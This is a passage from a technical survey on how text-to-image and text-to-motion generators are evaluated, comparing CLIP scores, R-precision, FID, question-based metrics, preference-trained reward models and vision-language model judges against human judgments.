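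CLIP also cuts off a prompt after 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *GenEval 2*). A CLIP score therefore can't reflect whether an image follows any instructions after that point.

### Why these scores can disagree with people

The networks learn to match outputs with captions, and captions rarely mention faults. For example, a caption might say "a person walks forward" without saying whether the person's feet slide. Training therefore does little to make the embedding capture sliding feet or a sixth finger, although a labeller would notice either at once.

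A network can easily miss word order and relations for a similar reason. "A brown dog and a black cat" contains the same words as "a black dog and a brown cat". If the wrong captions in training are random, a network can usually find the right one from the objects alone. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) builds a stricter retrieval test for images, in which each wrong caption differs from the right one in exactly one object, attribute or relation. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh find that evaluation metrics in general reward plausible pictures over correct negation, counting and spatial relations.

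Separate networks may make this worse, because each one reduces its input to a single embedding before the two are compared. Voas and colleagues instead built MoBERT, a single network that takes the caption and the motion together as input and estimates the probability that they match. For single motions, its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with human ratings of how faithfully the motion followed the text, compared with 0.036 for R-precision. MoBERT was also trained with randomly chosen wrong captions, so harder captions can't explain the improvement.

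A generator may also have been trained with a network much like the one that scores it. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUMA*, trained a matching network on text and motion, then rewarded their generator for agreeing with it. The generator's top-1 R-precision was 0.556, well above the 0.511 for real motion, but the matching network accounts for little of that gap. Without it, top-3 R-precision fell only from 0.839 to 0.838, and the older generator they started from already scored 0.835, compared with 0.797 for real motion.

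Zhang and colleagues tested the same risk in a variant of DiMo, tuning it with a reward from a network trained much like the standard evaluator. Top-1 R-precision hardly changed, going from 0.528 to 0.526, while FID, which uses the standard evaluator's embeddings, improved from 0.050 to 0.041. The team kept a different reward for its main model because this one could "blur the separation between optimization and evaluation". Both experiments used networks similar to the evaluator, so training directly against the evaluator itself could have a larger effect.

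Image generators can also share a network with the metric that scores them. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev use CLIP to help encode the prompt. If CLIP encodes two different prompts almost identically, the generator may produce an image of the wrong one and still get a good CLIP score.

### The DiMo study

The February 2026 study of DiMo is the clearest case of R-precision disagreeing with human judgments. The table adds the other automatic scores to the results described earlier.

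| Source of motion | Top-1 | Top-3 | Multimodal distance | FID | Chosen over real motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.837 | 2.725 | 0.208 | 26% |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.818 | 2.862 | 0.047 | 40% |
| Real motion | 0.511 | 0.797 | 2.974 | 0.002 | – |

Top-3 R-precision and multimodal distance give the same ranking as top-1 R-precision, which is the reverse of the raters' ranking. Eight of the 16 models with a top-1 score in the paper's comparison scored higher than real motion.

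The raters judged only how well each motion fitted the text, which is what R-precision should measure. The animations appeared in random order, and each comparison with real motion used 200 samples. If the votes were independent, the 95% intervals are 20% to 32% for MotionGPT-3 and 33% to 47% for DiMo, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how they were recruited or how often they agreed with each other. The results contain no ties, so some choices may have been guesses. Participants may also have judged smoother animations to fit the text better, even though they were asked only about alignment.

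The three-way test is harder to interpret. DiMo received the most votes, but some people who chose the original MotionGPT might have preferred MotionGPT-3 to DiMo. R-precision did better here than the contrast with real motion suggests. It ranked two of the three pairs correctly, placing both newer models above MotionGPT (0.492).

FID got all three right, but its success with real motion is not evidence in its favour, because the score compares real motion with other real motion and is therefore near zero. FID also has the evaluator's weaknesses, since both scores use the same motion network.

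Zhang and colleagues didn't directly test their explanation that R-precision gives higher scores to motion that resembles the evaluator's training data. Alternatively, real people may do things their captions don't mention, such as scratching an arm before sitting down, while a generator produces a more typical version of the motion described. Under either explanation, scoring above real motion doesn't show that a model follows its prompts better than a real person did.

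### The 2023 study of motion metrics

R-precision did much better in the study by Voas and colleagues, at least for whole models. Paid workers rated 280 motions from each of four 2022 generators, plus 280 recordings. Each motion received three ratings from 0 to 4 for faithfulness and three for naturalness. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.65 for naturalness.

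The table adds other metrics to the Pearson correlations given earlier. For FID and the two distances, negative numbers indicate agreement.

| Metric | Models: faithfulness | Models: naturalness | Single motions: faithfulness | Single motions: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-precision | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| FID | −0.714 | −0.269 | – | – |
| Multimodal distance | −0.212 | −0.299 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
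| Body-path distance | −0.926 | −0.908 | −0.013 | 0.007 |
| MoBERT, without human ratings | 0.991 | 0.841 | 0.488 | 0.324 |

Body-path distance, an older and simpler score, compares how much the body's central point moves in a generated motion and in the recording for the same caption. Its scores for whole models matched people's judgments even more closely than R-precision's did.

The R-precision figures are slightly inflated because the team reported the best setting for each level, top-5 for models and top-2 for single motions. The model-level correlations are based on only five averages, so their 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.24 to 0.99 for R-precision (0.816) and from −0.93 to 0.80 for FID (−0.269). FID was also at a disadvantage because the samples were small. The study therefore can't establish that R-precision is better than FID at ranking models.

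R-precision can be useful for comparing models even though it is unreliable for single motions, because averaging over many motions removes most of the chance variation. Whether one motion counts as a hit depends heavily on which 31 wrong captions it is compared with. Over 280 motions, the hit rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to separate a model that scores 32% from one that scores 49%.

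The standard embeddings seem to contain little information about which single motions people will rate highly. The crude hit-or-miss scale of retrieval scores is only part of the problem, because multimodal distance gives each motion a precise number and its correlations for single motions were just as close to zero. Noisy ratings aren't the main cause either, since MoBERT correlated far better with the same ratings.

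The results for whole models can also be reconciled with the DiMo study. Published top-1 R-precision scores for generators from 2022 include 0.320 for MDM, 0.424 for TM2T and 0.491 for MotionDiffuse, which are far apart and all below the score of real motion. MotionGPT-3 and DiMo are only 0.025 apart, and both score above real motion. R-precision may distinguish a poor model from a decent one but be unreliable once models score above real motion, and researchers now mostly compare models in that range.

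### Asking questions about the image

Another approach is to ask a vision-language model whether the image contains what the prompt requested. *TIFA* (2023) introduced a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts with 25,000 questions and answers. A language model writes questions such as "What colour is the dog?", a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. VQAScore (2024) uses a single question, "Does this image show [prompt]?", and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes".

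Kamath and colleagues combine the two in Soft-TIFA, the metric for their benchmark GenEval 2. It asks one question for each "atom" of the prompt (an object, attribute, count or relation) and keeps the probability $p_k$ of each correct answer. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities describes how many atoms are right. The geometric mean is a stricter score for the whole prompt:

$$\text{GM} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

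Suppose the prompt is "two brown dogs chasing a cat" and the dogs in the image are asleep. The judge gives probabilities of 0.95 for "two", 0.90 for "brown", 0.98 for "dogs", 0.10 for "chasing" and 0.95 for "cat". TIFA would score the image 4/5, or 0.80. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.60.

A person would call this image wrong. The geometric mean penalises the error more than the others do, but the penalty shrinks as prompts get longer. With ten atoms, one scoring 0.10 and nine scoring 0.95, the geometric mean would be 0.76.

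### How well the questions agree with people

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with between three and ten atoms each. Annotators checked every atom in a sample of images from eight generators. Kamath and colleagues calculated each metric's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC was 94.5% for the geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

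These figures are high partly because the prompts differ so much in difficulty. Most correct images come from short prompts and many incorrect ones from long prompts, so separating easy prompts from hard ones raises a metric's AUROC. Labellers choose the better of two images for the same prompt, and the AUROC doesn't measure how often a metric would rank those two images correctly.

The geometric mean ranked 26 of the 28 pairs of generators the same way people did. But its values were too high to read as the percentage of correct images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while annotators found that it got every atom right in 31.0% of its images.

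Agreement with people can also decline as generators change. The original GenEval, from 2023, uses an object detector and CLIP instead of questions. At its release, it matched human judgement on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues repeated the check with 23,226 annotations and found that GenEval now underrates newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored highest with people, at 93.1%, but its GenEval score was 75.4%, below those of Qwen-Image and Bagel. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes missed objects that newer models drew in an unfamiliar way, such as a dining table without chairs.

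VQAScore drifted in the same way. Each judge model's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than the judge and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments fell less, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar images.

Agreement was much weaker in other tests. *SANEval* (2026), a benchmark that relies on object detection, reports a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.222 for its own scores and −0.030 for GenEval's.

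### Harder prompts from real users

GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates, while *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 long, demanding prompts selected from Arena's users. These average about 430 words and 30 yes-or-no questions each. CLIP would cut off most of the prompts near the beginning.

The questions form a hierarchy. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the judge first checks for a cat and a chair, then asks about the colours and the sitting. If a model draws a red dog on the blue chair instead, a simple checklist might give it 4 out of 5, if the judge credits the dog with being red and sitting. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, the image automatically fails the questions about the cat's colour and sitting because there is no cat, so it scores 2 out of 5.

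To test possible judges, one person answered 1,810 questions about images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time, though always answering "yes" would have matched 70% of the person's answers. The two best judges identified between 81% and 85% of the requirements that the images failed to meet, while a weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, identified only 49%.

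A lenient judge makes models look more alike. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 99% of the requirements that the images met. At the judge's error rates, a model that truly meets 90% of its requirements would score 94%, and one that meets 60% would score 80%, which cuts the difference from 30 points to 14. The test images came from a fairly old generator, so the judge's accuracy could differ on newer models.

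The ranking depends little on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no model moved by more than one place. Scores from the two sets of questions agreed less well on individual prompts, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the 11 models.

Ban and colleagues conclude that a high rank on Arena does not predict how faithfully a model follows its prompts. However, the rank correlation between the two scores in their table is about 0.64, so they do agree, though only partly. Much of the mismatch comes from Recraft V4, which ranks 4th of 11 on the benchmark but 29th on Arena. The team suggests that voters sometimes put looks ahead of accuracy. Prompt length may also matter, because the benchmark's prompts are about four times as long as typical prompts sampled from Arena.

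### What the questions leave out

A checklist covers only what the prompt mentions, so an image of two brown dogs chasing a cat can get a perfect score even if its colours are muddy or one dog has five legs. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators whether each image was of good quality, but only to keep quality from influencing their answers about alignment, and they left the quality answers out of the analysis. *DynEval* (2026) argues for judging alignment and image quality together.

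A checklist of questions may not be the best way to measure beauty. Ban and colleagues used one as a training reward, in place of a model trained on human preferences. An AI judge slightly preferred the results from the preference model, which also needed about a tenth as much computation.

Developers now also train for these benchmarks. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) built 50,000 training prompts for GenEval 2, separate from the official 800. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports a geometric mean of 84.3 for a system that can generate or edit an image up to five times per prompt, compared with a best score of 44.6 in the original paper less than a year earlier. Some of that increase is probably real progress, but a system can also learn what satisfies a particular judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) guards against this by having a second, unrelated model answer the same questions.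 This can expose a generator that exploits one judge's mistakes, but neither judge will penalise a fault the questions don't cover.

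## Reward models trained on human preferences as evaluators

A reward model learns from human comparisons, so it can penalise anything that regularly makes people prefer the other output, including faults that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers use reward models to grade outputs as well as to tune generators.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training has four steps:

1. Labellers compare two outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers record the winner.
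2. A network that has already learned from other data, called the backbone, converts the prompt and one of the outputs into a list of features.
3. A final calculation reduces those features to a single score. The same network scores the other output in the same way.
4. The training program compares the two scores with the recorded vote and adjusts the network to make that vote more probable.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt *p*, a preferred image $x^+$ and a rejected image $x^-$, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, write the loss as

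$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x^+, p) - r(x^-, p)\right)$$

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function from the leaderboard formula. A leaderboard fits one strength to each competing model, while a reward model calculates one for each output, including outputs that nobody has voted on.

If the preferred image scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives the preferred image a 69% chance of winning, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other image, the loss would be −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the network gave the other result, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Votes that the network predicted wrongly therefore change it more.

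Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, as with leaderboard ratings. The model learns from comparisons between images for the same prompt, so average scores from different sets of prompts are not comparable.

Reward models are built on different backbones. PickScore, an early reward model, computes its score from the dot product of CLIP's text and image embeddings. ImageReward, from the same year, uses BLIP to combine text and image features before computing a score. Newer reward models often start from a vision-language model. RewardDance, for example, uses the probability of a particular answer word as its score, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

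### Ties and uncertain votes

The loss above needs a winner, so ties require a decision. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore with ties included. They gave each image a target probability $p_i$, which is 1 for a winner, 0 for a loser and 0.5 for each image in a tie. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the network predicts, the loss is

$$L = p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{\hat{p}_1} + p_2 \log\frac{p_2}{\hat{p}_2}$$

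If one image clearly wins, the loser's term is zero and the winner's term equals the Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie between images that score 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.08. It falls to zero only when the scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead removed doubtful votes. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair the team had annotated, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% entered the training data. This makes the labels cleaner, but the network trains on fewer pairs of images that people like about equally.

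HPSv3 also models uncertainty by predicting a bell curve of scores for each image, with a mean and a spread, and averaging the chance of winning over both curves. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both spreads are 1, the first image's chance of winning is about 65%, down from 69% using the means alone. A mistaken label then distorts the scores less, because the network can widen the spread instead of forcing the scores apart. In the team's tests, modeling uncertainty raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on the team's own data and from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's. The backbone mattered far more. On the same HPSv3 data, a version built on CLIP reached 63.5%, and one built on a smaller vision-language model reached 66.3%.

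### From scores to a predicted win rate

To compare two generators, researchers give both the same prompts and score every image. In an invented example, a program declares a tie if the two images' chances of winning differ by less than 10 percentage points.

| Prompt | Score, model A | Score, model B | Chance that A is preferred | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | A wins |
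| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 52% | Tie |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 65% | A wins |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 60% | A wins |
| 5 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 7% | B wins |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.64 | 51% | – |

Model A has three wins, a tie and a loss, which gives it a preference score of 70%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 51%. Model B has the higher average score, because one terrible image from A outweighs A's small leads elsewhere.

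Counting wins tends to exaggerate the stronger model's lead, because a 60% chance of winning counts as a whole win. If A had a 60% chance on every prompt, counting would give it a 100% win rate, although people would choose it only 60% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives a better estimate of the human win rate, if the probabilities are accurate. A paper that reports a "win rate" from a reward model should therefore explain how it was calculated.

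Kirstain and colleagues chose the tie threshold by trying several values on a separate set of votes. A threshold that suits one reward model may not suit another, because their scores can be on different scales.

### Why researchers use them

A reward model can score a single output, which FID cannot do, and it takes the prompt into account. It needs no reference set of real images, so it can score images for a prompt such as "a galactic squid over the Earth", for which no photographs exist. Unlike CLIP and Inception, it is also trained on the kind of judgement researchers want to predict.

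Using a reward model as an evaluator takes the most effort at the start. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) describes these metrics as a user study whose results train a predictor that other researchers can reuse. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP and trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight GPUs, but collecting the votes took much longer.

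PickScore was also used to select one image from 100 candidates for each of 100 prompts. The candidates were generated by varying the prompt's wording and the random noise. Human judges preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons, and to an image from the unmodified prompt in 71.4%. Scoring all 10,000 images would have exhausted human labellers, but they had to judge only the final comparisons.

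### From HPS to DiT-Reward

The first of these datasets came from users choosing images for themselves. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) searched the history of a public chat channel where a bot produced up to four images per prompt and the user picked one to refine. They collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 people, used 20,205 of them to tune CLIP, and called the result the Human Preference Score (HPS).

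ImageReward instead used rankings from people paid to judge images by written criteria. Kirstain and colleagues returned to real users, with a web app that showed two images at a time and replaced the rejected one after each vote. HPSv2 used a larger dataset, HPDv2, with ten annotators per image. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues created HPDv3 by adding high-quality photographs and images from newer generators. They tested annotators against the choices of 20 professional artists before admitting them.

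DiT-Reward uses the same mixture of training data as HPSv3, but its backbone is an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It converts an image into the generator's internal format, adds a little noise because the generator was trained on noisy images, and passes it through the network with the prompt. It then averages the features from four layers and converts them into a score. The idea is that a network that can generate a plausible hand already contains information about what hands look like.

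The table shows how often each reward model picks the human favourite in its own type of data.

| Reward model | Year | Human choices in the data | Accuracy | Human figure for the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2023 | 25,205 | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| ImageReward | 2023 | 136,892 | 65.1% | – |
| PickScore | 2023 | 583,747 | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 798,000 | 83.3% | 59.9% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 1.5 million | 76.9% | 76.5% |
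| DiT-Reward | 2026 | As for HPSv3 | 77.6% | 76.5% |

These percentages come from different tests, so they do not show steady progress. HPS was tested on picking the favourite from up to four images, where guessing would succeed 26.1% of the time. PickScore's test gives half a point when either the user's vote or the metric's prediction is a tie, but not both, and the random baseline is 56.8%. Calling every pair a tie would also score 56.8% if 13.6% of the users' votes were ties.

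### What human agreement implies about accuracy

Several reward models seem to outperform people at matching human votes, but this is easier than it sounds because a model can predict the common taste, while each person votes according to their own. If 70% of people prefer the same image in each pair, two randomly chosen people will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular image will match a random person's vote 70% of the time.

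This helps explain the results for HPS and PickScore, whose test labels are the choices of individual users. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy "superhuman", but point out that the human experts it was compared with didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. These experts were friends and colleagues of the team. The test had only 500 pairs. If the experts judged all of them, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so PickScore's lead of 2.5 points could be chance.

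For HPDv2 and HPDv3, the human figures are what Ma and colleagues call "convergence", apparently the average agreement between annotators. If 59.9% is the chance that two HPDv2 annotators agree, even a perfect model could match only about 72% of their individual votes, since 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% would then be possible only if the test labels combine several votes or the test pairs are clearer than average.

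Combined labels also raise the standard a reward model should meet. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for HPDv3's labels. If the test labels meet it, a typical annotator would match them at least 90% of the time, so HPSv3's 76.9% is well below human performance even though it looks equal to the convergence figure.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Testing every reward model on the same datasets gives a fairer comparison. Most of the figures below come from Ma and colleagues, and the DiT-Reward results come from the DiT-Reward paper.

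| Metric | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | PickScore's pairs | ImageReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| DiT-Reward | 85.6% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |

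HPSv2 is 18 points less accurate on HPDv3 than on HPDv2, and PickScore is 14 points less accurate. HPDv3 contains images from newer generators that were not in these models' training data. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward were trained on HPDv3's own training pairs, so they may lead there partly because their training data came from the same generators and annotators.

The aesthetic predictor scores images without the prompt, yet it is more accurate than ImageReward on both HPDv2 and HPDv3. Visual appeal must therefore account for many of the votes in those datasets, and a reward model can reach respectable accuracy on them while learning little about prompt alignment.

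The table's score for HPSv3 on PickScore's pairs is disputed. When Yang, Ma and colleagues ran the released version of HPSv3 on those pairs with the official test procedure, it scored 65.1% instead of 72.8%. This 7.7-point gap is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring models in the table. DiT-Reward scores 66.7% on the same pairs, so it beats HPSv3 only if the lower figure is correct. The 2023 PickScore model scores higher than DiT-Reward on these pairs, which are from PickScore's own data.

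### Ranking whole generators

A reward model that often misjudges individual pairs of images can still rank generators correctly. Suppose people prefer model A on 60% of prompts, and a reward model picks the human favourite 70% of the time regardless of which generator made it. The reward model will then prefer A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. About 1,200 prompts would usually be enough to detect this smaller lead. The ranking can reverse if the errors favour one generator's style, and adding prompts won't fix that.

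Ma and colleagues compared the rankings from several metrics with a human ranking of widely used generators. HPSv3 had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, followed by HPSv2 (0.87), PickScore (0.81), ImageReward (0.77) and the aesthetic predictor (0.76). CLIP's correlation was only 0.30. HPSv3's Kendall correlation of 0.82 means it ordered about 91% of generator pairs the same way people did.

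The generators' average HPSv3 scores ranged from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors. As with FID, such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The top four averaged between 10.26 and 10.55, and a high correlation over the whole group is weak evidence that HPSv3 ranks those four correctly. HPSv3's training data also included votes on images from several of the same generators.

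### Direct comparisons with FID

Wu and colleagues tested whether FID could distinguish the images that users chose from those they rejected. No real images existed for the users' prompts, so the team searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, for the closest match to each of 10,000 prompts. They then calculated FID against those matches for 10,000 chosen and 10,000 rejected images, and found no significant difference. The Inception Scores were also nearly the same, at 16.27 for the chosen images and 16.23 for the rejected ones.

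This test puts FID at a disadvantage because both sets came from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt, so their overall distributions should be very similar. Even an excellent distribution-level metric might find only a small difference. Some choices also reflected personal taste, since other people could identify the user's favourite only 42% of the time. The result shows that FID can miss what makes people choose one image over another, but it doesn't show that FID ranks different generators wrongly.

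Kirstain and colleagues compared three image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0), each at guidance strengths of 3, 6 and 9, which gave nine entries. Each entry generated one image for each of 100 COCO captions. Human judges ranked the nine images for each caption, with ties allowed, and the team converted the rankings into win rates.

PickScore scored the same images one by one. FID can't score a single image, so the entry with the lower FID was counted as the winner of every comparison. The correlation with the human win rates was 0.917 for PickScore and −0.900 for FID. Because a lower FID already counted as a win, the negative correlation means that FID ranked the entries almost in reverse of the human order.

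The likely cause is guidance, as Kirstain and colleagues suggest. Stronger guidance produces vivid images that people tend to like but that look less like COCO's ordinary photographs. It also reduces variety, which the human judges couldn't assess from one image per entry. Because the nine entries come from only three underlying models, they mostly test whether a metric responds to guidance as people do. They are strong evidence against using FID to choose a guidance setting for attractive images, but weaker evidence about comparisons between unrelated models.

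PickScore also had an advantage because its training data included images from two of the three models at various guidance strengths, although the COCO captions were unlike its usual prompts.

A larger test used 14,000 votes by real users on 45 configurations of four underlying models at many guidance strengths. The team calculated Elo ratings from the votes and again from each metric's predictions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP. The test did not include FID. PickScore's training data came from the same app as the votes, which may explain part of its lead over HPS and ImageReward.

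### Reward models for human motion

Researchers working on motion generation have much less preference data. Sheng and colleagues trained a reward model, but it memorised its few examples. Their labellers agreed on 84% of a sample, so a shortage of data was probably a bigger problem than inconsistent votes.

MotionCritic, the reward model from *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, had more than 20 times as many pairs. Its 85% accuracy on unseen pairs and the labellers' 84% agreement come from different motions and different questions, so the similar figures don't show that MotionCritic matches human performance.

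Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *MotionRL*, used MotionCritic as one of three rewards for tuning a text-to-motion generator. The other two measured how close a motion's embedding was to that of its text and to that of the real recording. MotionCritic's training loss has the same form as for images:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(C(m^{+}) - C(m^{-})\right)$$

Here $m^{+}$ is the preferred motion, $m^{-}$ is the rejected one and *C* is the score. The score depends only on the motion, so MotionCritic can give a high score to a figure that walks gracefully across the room when the prompt is "a person sits down". It measures fidelity, and prompt alignment needs a separate metric.

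Liu and colleagues tested different combinations of rewards on HumanML3D.

| Rewards used for tuning | R-precision, top-1 | FID | MotionCritic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic only | 0.519 | 0.090 | 0.495 |
| Text match and closeness to the recording | 0.528 | 0.064 | 0.465 |
| All three | 0.531 | 0.064 | 0.494 |

Adding MotionCritic to the other two rewards raised the MotionCritic score from 0.465 to 0.494 and left FID unchanged. The increase may reflect smoother or more natural movement that FID did not detect, but it is not independent evidence that the motion improved, because the generator was tuned to raise that score.

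The team also ran a small human study, in which four to six volunteers compared animations for each of 30 prompts. They report that MotionRL's motions did better than those of other models, but 30 prompts leave a wide margin of error. The study also compared finished models rather than the rows of the table, so it can't establish whether MotionCritic's reward caused the improvement. A human comparison of the last two rows would test that.

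### Trained reward models against general AI judges

Researchers can also ask a general vision-language model (VLM) which of two images is better. A VLM judge works from written instructions, without preference training. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) compared these judges with preference-trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. The prompts tested skills such as reasoning and drawing legible text.

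Three professional annotators judged each pair on a seven-point scale. The team discarded ties, pairs with an average rating near the middle, and pairs with widely differing ratings. About half the pairs remained, and annotators agreed on 95.3% of them. Removing the disagreements raised this figure, so it doesn't show how often people agree on unfiltered pairs.

Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so a judge that always chose the first image would score 50%.

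| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | No preference training | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | Trained reward model | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | Trained reward model | 54.7% |
| PickScore | Trained reward model | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Trained reward model | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | Trained reward model | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLM judge | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | VLM judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VLM judge | 64.1% |
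| GPT-5 | VLM judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM judge | 74.4% |

Preference training improves accuracy. UnifiedReward, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 9.4 points higher than the same model without that training. Larger general models do better still. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the small differences among the best three reward models could be due to chance, but GPT-5's 10-point lead over HPSv3 is too large for chance to explain.

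The way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs lowered most of these scores. Before human annotation, nine VLM judges voted on every pair in both orders, and the team dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the votes agreed. This removed pairs that were easy for those judges, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The filtering probably lowered their scores more than those of the trained reward models, which took no part in the selection, so it is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 came out ahead. All the evaluators would probably do better on an ordinary mix of easy and hard pairs.

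Hu and colleagues suggest that the reward models do poorly because many were trained on older images, such as those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. This can't be the whole explanation, since HPSv3's training data included images from much newer generators. The demanding prompts may also matter, because a reward model that can't read the text in a poster or work out what a puzzle requires has to rely on appearance.

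The result reverses on the datasets behind PickScore and HPSv3, where *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLM judges can be up to 10% worse than trained reward models. Qwen3-VL-32B picked the human favourite in 63.8% of PickScore's pairs and 62.6% of HPSv3's, close to its 64.1% on the newer benchmark. HPSv3's accuracy dropped from 76.9% on its own data to 60.2% on the newer benchmark. A trained reward model is therefore a good choice when the images and voters are like those in its training data, and a strong VLM judge is safer for new generators and complicated prompts.

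Accuracy also depends on whether both outputs come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Outputs from one generator tend to differ less, which makes the better one harder to pick. The higher figures are therefore a better guide to accuracy when ranking generators, and the lower ones when picking the best of several outputs from one generator.

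A judge with only modest accuracy can still be useful for picking outputs. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of eight images from the generator FLUX for each prompt, which raised FLUX's score on a separate benchmark from 73% to 79%. Across seven VLM judges, those that were more accurate on the preference pairs tended to make better selections, with a correlation above 0.8.

### Judges that write or learn their own criteria

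Newer systems combine preference training with the flexibility of a VLM judge. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that first writes a rubric for the prompt, with a weight for each criterion, and then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion. For example, if a prompt asks for a concert poster with the word "BLUE", the rubric might give spelling a weight of 0.5, composition 0.3 and colour 0.2. A plain poster with the right spelling that scores 4, 2 and 2 has a weighted total of 3.0. It beats a beautiful poster that says "BLEU" and scores 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 2.5.

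Human votes don't include rubrics, so Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each pair of images and the human winner, and asked it for a rubric and scores that would explain the choice. They discarded any explanation whose total scores favoured the image people had rejected. The training set had 31,835 pairs, far fewer than HPSv3's 1.5 million.

RubricRM's 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on the same text-to-image benchmark, between GPT-5 (70.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (74.4%). A small trained model can therefore compete with much larger general ones. RubricRM's model may have had a slight advantage because EvalMuse, one of its training sources, also supplied some of the benchmark's prompts, although Hu and colleagues used only test portions to limit such overlap.

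Kao and colleagues use even less human data. Their system asks a VLM to explain the human choice in 256 pairs and turns the explanations into general rules. For each rule, a VLM judge gives the probability that an image satisfies it, and the image's score is a weighted sum:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P(\text{yes} \mid r_j, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the image, $r_j$ a rule and $w_j$ its weight. The program fits the weights with the same logistic loss as an ordinary reward model, plus a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. It then requests new rules to cover the pairs it still gets wrong. Readers can inspect the rules and weights, whereas PickScore and HPSv3 give only a single score.

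## Where learned evaluators fail, and how human votes correct them

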